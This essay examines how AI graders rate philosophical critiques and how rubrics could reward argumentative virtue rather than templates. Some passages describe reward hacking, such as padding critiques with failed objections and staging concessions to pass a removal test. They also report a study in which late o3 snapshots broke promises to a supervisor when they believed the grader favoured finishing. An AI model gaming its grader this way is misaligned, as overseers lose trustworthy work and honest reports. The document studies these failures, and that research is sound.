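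Models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version of LMCA. The researchers picked some of these because the best model graders disagreed about them, and others because those graders rated them highly, sometimes by mistake. LMCA therefore contains quite a few bad critiques that look convincing. An expert typically spends 5 to 15 minutes rating a critique of a short text. The experts don't see who wrote the critique, though they can often tell when a model did.

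### Two critiques of one proof

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to happen from purely descriptive premises. One of the positions in LMCA presents the following argument as a counterexample. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises seem to be descriptive, since the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether that person's beliefs are true.

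Two of the critiques make almost the same reply, that the argument is valid but one of its premises already makes a claim about what ought to happen. One critique wrongly applies this to the first premise because it contains the word "ought". That premise only reports a belief, so someone who thinks that nobody has any moral duties could still accept it. The other critique correctly applies it to the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it.

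Three experts rated both critiques on scales from 0 to 1. The model Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken one too.

| | Mistaken critique, experts | Mistaken critique, Opus 4 | Correct critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central is the claim it attacks? | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| How far does it refute that claim? | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| How much of it is correct? | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

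Opus 4 came close to seeing the problem. It wrote that the first premise is "grammatically descriptive", but decided that the premise contains a hidden moral claim and called this a well-known fallacy. It also praised the critique for being clear and focused, which was fair. Cooper and colleagues count this verdict among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but consider it typical in that the model reached it without much thinking. They found that worked examples in the prompt can make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

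A grader could hardly tell the two critiques apart by their wording. Both are short and precise, and both object to something the argument needs. The grader has to work out what each premise commits a person to in order to distinguish them.

### Measuring the damage

The experts follow a long rubric with seven dimensions, of which the most important are centrality and strength. The rubric defines centrality as the proportion of the position that would collapse if the attacked claims were false. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third, because if X is false, the chance of Z falls from 75% to 50%. Strength is the proportion of the attacked claims that the critique refutes.

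Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the damage to the whole position. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and a reader who began fully convinced should end up 75% convinced.

The product of a critique's centrality and strength is more reliable than either number alone, because it is often unclear exactly which claim a critique attacks. One position praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, and claims that it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique describes Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote would be for both A and B, but if C has no chance and B might beat A, she should vote only for A. One expert gave this critique a centrality of 0.34 and a strength of 0.94, while another gave it 0.50 and 0.55. They seem to disagree sharply about strength,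 but the products are similar, at 0.32 and 0.28.

The other dimensions are correctness (how much of what the critique says is true), clarity, dead weight (how much of the text contributes nothing), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and an overall score. The overall score starts as the product of strength and centrality, which the expert then adjusts for insight, errors and padding.

Several kinds of bad objection score poorly under these definitions, even when they are well written. A straw man scores low on centrality. In the rubric's example, an author argues that perfect memory makes AI agents *potentially* very dangerous, and a critic describes an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. The objection's strength is fairly high because it refutes the claim that memory always makes agents dangerous, but its centrality is very low because the author never made that claim.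 An objection also scores low on centrality if it attacks what the author's allies usually think rather than what the author wrote. If an author claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first system elects more extremists has a centrality of 0.

Generic complaints get low ratings for strength. A critique that only says a position doesn't justify its claims should generally get 0, as should one that only reports that most philosophers disagree. Complaining that a text ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" is dead weight unless the critic names the complexities and explains why they matter. The critic's tone doesn't affect strength, so "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" get the same rating if the same reasons follow. Kimi K2's rules against hedging and Anthropic's measure of opposing views would both treat those two sentences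 differently.

The rubric also has a rule about charity. When a position has several plausible readings, the expert should judge the critique mainly by the reading on which it does worst, so a critic gains little by choosing the reading that is easiest to attack. This resembles what Govier calls moderate charity. Lewiński asked which side should get the benefit of the doubt, and in this dataset the defender gets it, but only within what the text could literally mean.

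### Failed objections cost nothing

A model trained on these ratings could exploit a rule that generally lets a critic add bad arguments to a good one without lowering the product of centrality and strength. Suppose a position depends equally on two claims, and a critic refutes one and ignores the other. Centrality is 0.5, strength is 1, and the product is 0.5. If the critic adds a hopeless objection to the other claim, centrality rises to 1 because the critique now attacks the whole position, strength falls to 0.5 because only half of the attack succeeds, and the product is still 0.5. According to the rubric, even a critique in which 90% of the arguments are wrong should generally get the same product as one that contains only the good argument.

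The rule makes sense as a way to measure damage, since one sound refutation is enough to defeat a position whatever else the critic wrote. But a model rewarded for the product would have a reason to list every objection it could think of, because an extra objection might succeed and would almost never lower the score.

The other dimensions give some protection. False claims lower correctness, and independent objections lower the single-issue rating. The rubric also suggests that a perfect refutation buried in a waffling, error-filled critique might deserve an overall score of only 0.5. But the grader decides how much to deduct, and a true but trivial objection doesn't lower correctness at all.

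### Where the experts disagreed

To find out how much the ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, and two others rate some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed.

The table compares each set of ratings with the average of the experts' final ratings. The distance combines the gaps on all dimensions, with half the weight on the overall score. A distance of 0 would mean perfect agreement.

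| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Discussion brought the experts' ratings closer together, and even their first ratings were closer to the final average than those of GPT-5, the best model at the time. This comparison slightly favors the experts, because the average is of their own final ratings. A comparison without this bias had a similar result. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper had both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

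By the end, nearly all of the large disagreements had shrunk to at most 0.3 between any two raters, but three stayed large. One was about an intuition pump, and the other two were about what a text meant and whether its author had already taken a point into account.

Interpretation was perhaps the biggest source of persistent disagreement across the dataset. For example, one position is a blog post by Oesterheld about beliefs concerning one's own place in the world, such as who one is or what time it is. The raters debated whether the post concludes only that these beliefs still matter to readers who sympathise with a certain pragmatist view, or also that the pragmatist view is compelling. A critique of pragmatism is much more central on the second reading. Oesterheld was a member of the research team, so the raters had more help than most graders can expect.

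Vague critiques cause a related problem when an expert already knows a good objection. The expert may read a critique that comes close to it and have to decide whether the critic actually made it. Cooper and colleagues found this especially hard with text written by models, which sometimes seem to make a correct point "by accident" and then show that they haven't understood it. The graders in medicine and science who treated unstated claims as stated faced the same temptation to give credit for a point the text hadn't made.

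The other persistent problem was judging whether a point was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know it and hold the position anyway. If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, the reply that it could have downsides deserves a 0, since everybody knows that policies can have downsides. In a harder case, the position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary, and the critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The four experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Anyone who proposes relocating people presumably knows that this overrides their choices. But the position never mentions those choices, so its author may not have given them enough weight.

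The objection about freedom in Reply A is very similar. A supporter of compulsory voting almost certainly knows that it stops people from staying at home. Some experts might therefore give Reply A little credit for raising the objection, while others might think that supporters still need to answer it.

These two problems matter greatly for a rubric that rewards charity and anticipating objections. A grader judging charity has to decide what the original text means. Grading anticipation requires deciding whether an objection would tell the author anything new, and whether a passing remark shows that the author has already dealt with it. Trained experts with a detailed rubric found these judgments hard, so a reward for either virtue will probably be noisier than a reward for a clear thesis.

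Cooper and colleagues think many of the disputes arose because the texts gave too little background to show what their authors took for granted. In one case, the position compares selecting a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby, and the critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. That view appeals to many people at first, but philosophers know of serious problems with it, and the raters sometimes disagreed about how much those problems should count. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by giving the grader more context, such as who the audience is.

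Software can determine whether one argument defeats another if the arguments need no interpretation. *ArgGYM* (2026) describes twelve kinds of task in which the arguments follow formal rules, including rules that allow exceptions, and a program works out which arguments survive. The researchers used the program's results as a reward to train a small model, which more than doubled the share of new problems the model solved completely and improved its performance on some outside tests. But before a program like this could assess Aunt Dahlia's proof, someone would have to translate it into the formal language and decide whether the second premise is a moral claim, which is what the two critiques disagree about.

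### How well models rate arguments

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. Another 20% comes from the multiple-choice questions on decision theory, and the remaining 20% from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate "A and B" as more likely than "A".

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal grader would score only about 85. If a perfect model could get 100 on the other two tests, the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. The highest index score as of August 10, 2026 was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5. With these weights, its LMCA score must have been at least 56. Scores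 were rising steadily, so newer models have probably come closer to the ceiling.

A correlation can't show whether a grader is too generous, since adding 0.2 to every rating leaves it unchanged. This generosity does little harm in training methods like GRPO, where ranking the replies correctly matters more. Cooper and colleagues measured ranking in 2025 by showing models several critiques of the same position. If a model ranks two critiques in the wrong order, its penalty is the difference between the expert's ratings of them, so the penalty is 0.02 for swapping critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43, but 0.95 for swapping critiques rated 0.95 and 0.

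Random ratings gave an average penalty of 0.173, and GPT-5 had the lowest, at 0.080. A compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, got 0.131. Compression may have hurt its performance, and its brief prompt didn't include the full rubric. Still, its penalty was only about a quarter lower than that of random ratings, so a developer can't assume a grader that is reliable about medicine will also be reliable about philosophy.

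LMCA can also test how well models write objections. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing the experts' ratings of earlier critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues report that the model's ratings are fairly accurate, though writing doesn't yet count towards the index.

### Training a grader on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how researchers used LMCA in 2026 to improve a grader instead of just testing one. They had Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The rating is an average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating is 7.4. Training then shifted those probabilities towards the expert's rating. A grader trained this way needs little compute to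 run, and the experts don't have to write down their reasons.

The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained model ranked unseen critiques better than the untrained one every time. It closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers looked at the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

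| Who wrote the worthless critique | Number | Untrained grader's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more, untrained | Rated 0.9 or more, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The trained grader's rankings improved. A grader could also avoid such mistakes by rating everything lower, but that would not improve its rankings.

The untrained grader may have overrated the models' critiques because they sound fluent and confident. But some of those critiques are in LMCA because other model graders had overrated them, so this one was likely to overrate them too. A grader could also improve just by learning to recognise who wrote each critique, because the models' critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

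To check for this, the researchers tested the grader on reworded versions of the critiques, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear. The trained grader did worse in two of the five tests, possibly because training stopped too early. When the researchers trained four times as long on one of the divisions, the ranking error fell from 0.098 before any training to 0.055 on the translations, and from 0.111 to 0.053 on the English originals. This longer run used only 262 critiques.

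These tests make it unlikely that the grader merely memorised the wording of the training critiques. As the researchers acknowledge, it could still be relying on superficial features that survive rewording. The untrained grader's ratings hardly changed when the researchers reworded the critiques, so whatever made it overrate worthless ones probably survived the rewording. A template for displaying a virtue, such as anticipating objections, could survive in the same way, since "some may object that" and "critics might reply that" both introduce an objection. The grader also learned largely from the judgment of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique in the dataset.

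The researchers have not yet trained a model to write critiques that this grader rates highly. They call this a natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. The grader's perfect result on worthless critiques gives limited reassurance. It made no mistakes in 58 cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Also, nobody wrote those critiques to fool this grader, whereas training would favour whichever kinds it still gets wrong.

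## Is writing as a virtuous arguer would the same as having the virtue?

Suppose a developer had a grader that no template could fool. A model trained with it would learn to write what a charitable and careful arguer would write. This leaves open whether the model would be charitable and careful. Aristotle asked a version of this question about justice.

### Just acts and just people

In *The conditions of virtuous action as distinct from artistic production*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle deals with a puzzle about his view that people become just by doing just acts. The puzzle is that anyone who does just acts already seems to be just, as anyone who writes grammatically already seems to know grammar.

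He answers that even grammar doesn't work like this. Someone can write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone else told them what to write. Virtue also requires more than a craft does. We can judge a craftsman's product on its own, but to act as a just person does, someone must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because an inspector is watching does a just act, but not in the way a just person does it.

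In the same way, a model could write a fair restatement of an opponent's view because its instructions asked for one, or because fair restatements have scored well. Reply A leaves out the poor, so it isn't what a charitable arguer would write, whatever produced it. Aristotle's question only arises for replies that a charitable arguer could have written.

His view also gives the best argument for rewarding outward behaviour. He thought that nobody could become good without practising good acts, and he compared people who only theorise about virtue to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then ignore the advice. *Educating for Intellectual Virtue* (Kotzee, Carter and Siegel, 2019) summarises Myles Burnyeat's classic account of how the practice works. A learner who repeats an act finds out how to do it, sees that it is good, begins to enjoy it, and comes to want to do it for its own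 sake. A pupil who has to restate an opponent's view before attacking it may discover that the view is better than it looked, and may then want to check other views in the same way.

This argument supports rewarding real charity rather than templates. A pupil who keeps writing "their view deserves respect" is practising a phrase, and even a good sentence frame helps only if the pupil fills in the blank thoughtfully. The argument also depends on what the learner learns from the practice. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the rewarded text, which might be a habit of looking for the opponent's actual reasons or a habit of working out what the grader wants.

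### Ability and motive

The philosopher Ernest Sosa brought the idea of an intellectual virtue into the modern theory of knowledge in a 1980 paper, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes two ways philosophers have used the term since. Reliabilists such as Sosa count faculties like perception and memory as intellectual virtues, while responsibilists such as Linda Zagzebski mean character traits like open-mindedness.

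If charity is a reliable ability, it is roughly the ability to find the reasons an author was giving. A text-based reward suits this account well. A developer can collect a model's reconstructions of many authors' arguments, count how often they are right, and reward the model for improving. The model's internal workings matter only if they make the ability less reliable.

Zagzebski requires a good motive as well as reliable success. Baehr (2023), in *Educating for Good Thinking*, says a virtue consists of competence, motivation and judgement. An open-minded person, for example, is good at taking up other points of view, wants to do so, and can tell when it is worthwhile. The motive must include some concern for truth or understanding for its own sake. Someone who reasoned carefully only to win arguments with their partner or gain their peers' admiration would not have the virtue of carefulness.

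Essays are good evidence of competence. They also show something about judgement, but only if the grader looks for it. Baehr points out that a person can take up other perspectives at the wrong time or about the wrong ideas, and that someone who obsesses over their own limitations may have a vice, such as servility, instead of humility. A rubric that gives points for an objection in every essay trains a model to raise objections but discourages it from judging when to raise them. The model would not learn to follow Harrell's advice to leave counter-arguments out of short papers.

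Essays reveal least about motive. How a trait arose doesn't settle the motive behind it. Parents praise children for telling the truth, and some of those children grow up to tell it when nobody will praise them. So the fact that training favours whatever the grader approves of doesn't show that a model rewarded for its arguments is like a person who is careful only to win admiration. Nor could a grader find out by reading a language model's essays whether it can have a concern for truth at all.

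### Does a good argument need a good arguer?

Philosophers who study argument disagree about whether the arguer's virtue affects the argument itself. Andrew Aberdein, a leading defender of virtue argumentation theory, proposes to explain how good arguments are by the qualities of the people who give them. *Arguing as a Virtuous Arguer Would Argue* (Gascón, 2015) quotes Daniel Cohen's view that an accidentally good argument is not as good as a virtuously produced one. Cohen compares the accidental argument to a lucky guess, which isn't knowledge even when it is true. Similarly, arguers who hit on a good argument by accident don't earn credit for it.

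In *Virtue and Argument*, Bowell and Kingsbury (2013) reply that a good argument is one whose premises sufficiently justify its conclusion. Someone might learn to recite a valid argument without seeing that it is valid, or while wrongly believing that its premises are false. The reciter shouldn't be persuaded by it, but a listener who understands it and has good reason to accept the premises should be. If the quality of an argument depended on the speaker, nobody could borrow a good argument and be confident that it was still good.

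The dispute continues. Aberdein (2014), in *In Defence of Virtue*, answered the charge that virtue theorists commit the ad hominem fallacy (attacking the arguer instead of the argument). Paglieri (2015), in *Bogency and Goodacies*, thinks Bowell and Kingsbury chose the wrong target, because a virtue theory doesn't have to explain what makes an argument cogent. Harvey Siegel doubts that virtue theory can evaluate arguments considered only as sets of propositions. Aberdein (2023) addresses that doubt in *Virtues Suffice for Argument Evaluation*, and Siegel (2024) responds to him and other critics in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments*.

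For grading a finished text, Bowell and Kingsbury seem right. Reply B's point about random ballots is as good or bad as it would be if Destri had written it. But one of their examples shows why a reader might still care about the writer. Someone argues that Tom is probably not fluent in German, because Tom is a New Zealander and only 2% of New Zealanders are. The premises may be true and the inference reasonable, but the speaker may know that Tom is New Zealand's ambassador to Germany. Whether to accept the conclusion depends partly on whether this speaker would have mentioned that he is the ambassador.

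Bowell and Kingsbury can accommodate the example by treating it as a doubt about an unstated premise, that nothing unusual about Tom affects the odds. An essay that anticipates objections relies on a similar premise. The reader sees two objections with good answers and tends to assume that the writer hasn't left out a stronger one. An expert who can evaluate the whole case needs only a good argument, but most readers have to trust the writer's selection, so they also need a writer who would have mentioned the strongest objection.

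Gascón takes a middle position. In logic, we assess an argument as we assess a chair, without asking about the carpenter's character, but a virtuous arguer must also understand the argument and be able to defend it. David Godden imagined an automated device that reliably produces good arguments, and held that we ought to be moved by them. Gascón answered that the device couldn't respond to questions or objections, because it wouldn't understand what it had produced. Building on a comparison by Julia Annas, Gascón likened it to a person who repeats a sentence of Italian but can't follow the reply.

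In a footnote, Gascón added that a device that could do all this might count as an arguer capable of virtue. Language models now routinely answer questions about their arguments, so Gascón's test no longer separates them from human arguers. The test may also have been too easy. As Cohen says, "skillful arguers can be quite vicious", and a clever lawyer can defend a case indefinitely without caring whether it is right.

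### Rules, examples and judgement

Baehr wants schools to cultivate intellectual virtues, and Kotzee and colleagues object that teachers have no good method for doing it. On the Aristotelian view, no set of rules specifies what virtue requires, so the teacher holds up admirable thinkers and asks pupils to practise being like them. If a pupil doesn't see what to copy, telling them to "be intellectually courageous" won't help, just as advice to think carefully won't help a ship's captain who needs a route for a hazardous voyage. Courses in logic and critical thinking, by contrast, teach principles that pupils can apply step by step, and there are established tests of whether pupils have learned them.

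Kotzee and colleagues also argue that imitating virtuous people can be a mistake for someone who isn't yet virtuous. They describe a politician who is trying to stop exaggerating. A journalist asks a question that the politician can't answer. An honest and open thinker would explore the question aloud, but this politician would soon start making things up, so a short, unhelpful reply may be best. Similarly, a good scholar might offer a charitable reconstruction of an obscure author's argument, but a model that tends to invent details about such authors might do better to only quote them.

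Baehr replies that teachers can give much more specific guidance, such as asking pupils to check whether each premise supports the ones around it, or to think about why an intelligent and informed person might disagree. Baehr accepts that pupils need logic lessons too, but says that knowing the rules of inference is a modest achievement by itself, and that critical thinking is just as hard to teach once the aim is for pupils to use the rules and care about using them.

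Baehr's instructions resemble the prompt-specific criteria that worked better than a general list in *Rubrics as Rewards*. But such criteria usually help a pupil more than a model, because the teacher explains what to look for, while the model typically receives only a score.

Anthropic faced a similar choice between rules and judgement when it wrote a constitution for its Claude models, a document describing the character and values it wants them to have. In the version published in January 2026, the company generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make it harder for a user to manipulate the model, and it keeps a few for cases where a mistake would be extremely harmful. But the people who write rules can't foresee every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat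 its purpose.

The constitution gives another reason. Anthropic thinks that training a model on a narrow behaviour can change its behaviour much more broadly. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might generalise that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. By the same reasoning, a model trained to put an objection into every essay could learn that the purpose of an essay is to satisfy a checklist. This is a reason for a policy, not an experimental result, and Anthropic concedes that judgement is harder to evaluate than compliance with a rule. Kotzee and colleagues say much the same about testing pupils for virtue.

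### Virtue without a theory of motives

A developer can set motive aside and ask how far the behaviour persists. On this view, a model is charitable to the degree that it treats opposing arguments fairly in new cases, without a grader, and when being fair means losing the point. This keeps much of what Aristotle required of virtue. Behaviour that carries over to unfamiliar subjects is evidence of something like a settled character, and behaviour that continues without a reward is evidence that the reward wasn't the only reason for it.

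Being charitable to an opponent can mean weakening your own argument. Reply B supplied a premise that suited its objection about random ballots, when a fairer version would have made the objection less decisive. One lapse shows little about a writer. But a model that regularly supplied easily defended premises for views it was supporting and vulnerable ones for views it was attacking would lack charity, however politely it wrote.

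Baehr could object that persistent behaviour can come from the wrong motive. A columnist might always be fair to opponents, but only because an important critic could be reading. The columnist's articles may never differ from those of someone who wants to understand the other side, yet on Baehr's account only the second writer has the virtue. This is a good reason not to treat persistence as a full theory of virtue. The motive matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on the articles, unless the columnist learns that the critic has retired, since the fairness may then stop. A developer testing for persistence would therefore have to include cases where the model has no reason to expect a grader, and it is hard to know what a model expects.

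The standard also has to allow for degrees, because people would fail a strict version. Kotzee and colleagues mention evidence that people are more likely to accept a written claim when it is easy to read, and more likely to trust a speaker who talks quickly. Some philosophers use findings like these to question whether anyone has stable intellectual traits.

### When the grader and the developer want different things

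A model that seeks reward from its grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

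The two parties' preferences had to conflict. In early trials, the researchers taught models about one party's preference at a time, and the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that served its users might then follow the grader's taste only because it thought the users had the same taste.

The researchers applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one coding task, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

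| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot could be very honest, but mainly when it believed the grader wanted honesty. It often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate comparison, a version of another model trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for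 the unmodified model.

This is a problem for the hopeful comparison with Aristotle. Burnyeat's learner starts by acting for external reasons and comes to value the act, whereas more training made o3's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. More varied training examples might not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences earns full reward on those too.

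The run wasn't an attempt to teach honesty, so it doesn't show that rewarding a virtue must fail. As a side effect, both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate in the earlier snapshot, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The researchers measured behaviour only on coding tasks, and they warn that a model may attend to graders in work that resembles its training and much less elsewhere. For a model trained with a philosophy rubric, that work would be essays. Researchers could use the same method to teach one copy of such a model that graders like easy targets while readers want fair restatements, teach another copy the opposite, and compare how each describes its opponents.

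## Can criteria be written that reward the virtue and not its template?

A developer can't infer a model's motives from its essays, but can change which essays score well. The presence-based checklist gave Reply A full marks, so the obvious remedy is to write criteria that Reply A fails and better-argued replies meet. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, mostly in medicine, science and code. Their methods reduce the reward for following a template, though a model can usually exploit something else.

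### Putting the hidden premise in the criterion

The simplest change is to write criteria for the particular question. For the argument about compulsory voting, "identifies an unstated premise" could become "explains that the argument works only if governments would lose some of the new votes by neglecting the poor", which stock wording can't meet.

Criteria are harder to satisfy with a template when they require reasoning and not just a mention. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant item raised the reward for medical answers but left it unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers, because the science criteria required steps of reasoning, such as deriving a threshold energy. A philosophy criterion should therefore require a reply to explain why the argument needs a premise, since a reply can mention the premise without showing any understanding of it.

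The drawback is that somebody has to find the premise first, for thousands of prompts, and may find the wrong one. Reply B's version of the premise was stronger than necessary, so a rubric that copied it would penalize a reply that found the weaker and better version. A model could also list six candidate premises to raise the chance that one matches. Asking for the single premise the argument most depends on would make that harder.

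### Penalties that extra writing can't buy back

A rubric can also deduct points for straw men and empty distinctions, but if the score is a weighted sum, a model can recover those points by adding something else the rubric rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a "failure clause", which names a fault that cancels the credit for a whole group of criteria. In a philosophy rubric, a reply that gives opponents a view they would reject might get no credit for its treatment of them, however many objections it discusses.

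Before any training, the researchers tested how such clauses affect the reward. Recommending a needless, risky medical test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8. The benefit after training was less certain. Removing the clauses lowered the score on physicians' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

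The easiest way to avoid a penalty for straw men is to say nothing about opponents, so the rubric also has to require a restatement of their position. To penalize empty distinctions, the rubric needs a way to identify them.

### The removal test

One way to write such criteria is to have the grader delete a passage and see what changes. A distinction was empty if every premise is just as plausible without it. For an objection, the grader checks whether deleting it should change the thesis or how much reason readers have to accept it.

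Cutting the objection about freedom and its answer from Reply A would remove only a platitude about healthy democracies and leave the thesis unchanged. In Reply B, the point about random ballots is the only reason to limit the conclusion to places where most of the new voters would vote in their own interest.

The test needs refining for objections that a writer answers completely. A better reply might raise the objection about freedom and answer that the law can allow blank ballots. Deleting both the objection and the answer would leave the thesis as it was, although both were worth including. The grader should therefore compare three versions of the text:

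- the full text
- the text with the objection but no answer
- the text with neither

A serious objection should make the second version less convincing than the third. If the answer is good, the full text should regain most of that lost persuasiveness or have a narrower thesis. Reply A fails because "freedom is not absolute" regains almost none of it.

A developer can use the same idea to test a rubric before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, deleting the key advice from medical answers changed the ordinary reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did. A developer could delete the sentence in Reply B that identifies the hidden premise, and add "some may object" to another reply. If the second edit changes the reward more than the first, the rubric needs rewriting.

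A model could pass the removal test by staging a concession. It would open with a thesis that is obviously too broad, raise the obvious exception, and retreat to the position it could have stated at the start. Deleting the objection would then make a difference, even though the objection hadn't improved the model's position. The test also multiplies the grader's work, and it can't detect an objection the model left out.

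### Scoring the two replies again

The most direct way to reward good objections is to scale the credit by how much damage they do. For the ratings of critiques described earlier, that is centrality multiplied by strength. A writer who raises an objection to their own argument also has to deal with it, so the credit needs a third factor:

credit = centrality × strength × quality of response

The response scores 1 if it answers the objection adequately or changes the thesis to account for it. The grader has to judge the objection's strength before considering the answer, because otherwise a good answer would make the objection look weak and reduce the credit.

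These values are illustrative:

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Response | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A: freedom to stay at home | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Reply B: random ballots | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The values follow the earlier assessment of the replies. Both objections attack something the case for compulsion depends on. Reply A barely supports or answers its objection, while Reply B explains a moderately damaging objection but narrows its thesis slightly too far.

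The earlier checklist gave 3 points each for the thesis and the objection, and 2 each for describing someone else's view and drawing a distinction. The next table changes one criterion at a time, and the changes accumulate.

| Rubric | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Original checklist | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Scale the credit for the objection | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Also require the distinction to pass the removal test | 0.51 | 0.60 |
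| Also require the restatement to mention the poor | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Scaling the objection isn't enough to reverse the ranking, because Reply A still gets 2 points for its empty distinction. Reply B moves ahead only when the rubric also stops awarding those points. The result also depends on the grader recognising a bad answer. If the grader thought the objection about freedom was strong (0.7) and accepted Reply A's answer to it (0.8), Reply A would score 0.67 in the third row and be ahead again.

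Scaled credit has another fault. A well-supported thesis may face only weak objections, so its author could never earn much, while a model could earn more by defending something doubtful. The grader could correct for this by comparing the objection with the strongest one available against that thesis, but someone would first have to find the strongest one.

### Defenders and adversaries

A second model could do some of this work. To test charity, a developer could give it the original argument, ask it to defend the view, and have it report anything the restatement omits or adds. A complaint such as "the argument was about the poor, and this version never mentions them" is easy to check against the original. But a model playing the defender might accept an improved version of the argument, as Lewiński's vague arguer did. Two models with similar training might also share a caricature of an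 unusual author.

The second model would act as an adversary to test whether a writer has anticipated objections. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method of this kind for biographies and computer code. One model writes an answer, a critic names the one thing most likely to be wrong with it, and an outside check determines whether the critic is right. The critic gets the reward if it is right, and the writer gets it otherwise. The critic needs to find only one failure because an answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement.

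On biographies of eight sentences, the larger of two models reached a factual precision of 0.889 with about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 with about 439,000. Variations on the method, tested with the smaller model, are more informative for philosophy:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
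| Critic learns alongside the writer | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Critic never changes | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Outside check gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

With a fixed critic, the writer partly learned to claim less. A philosophical writer could do the same by defending a tiny or vague thesis, so the rubric would still need a criterion for what the thesis rules out.

The random verdicts raise a more serious problem, since training on them left the writer slightly worse than no training. The biographies could be checked against Wikipedia, and code can be run, but nothing comparable can establish that an unanswered objection is damaging. A philosophy grader would do better than chance, and it wouldn't have to be flawless, since *RLAC* still improved code when the tests were imperfect. But nobody knows how accurate it would have to be.

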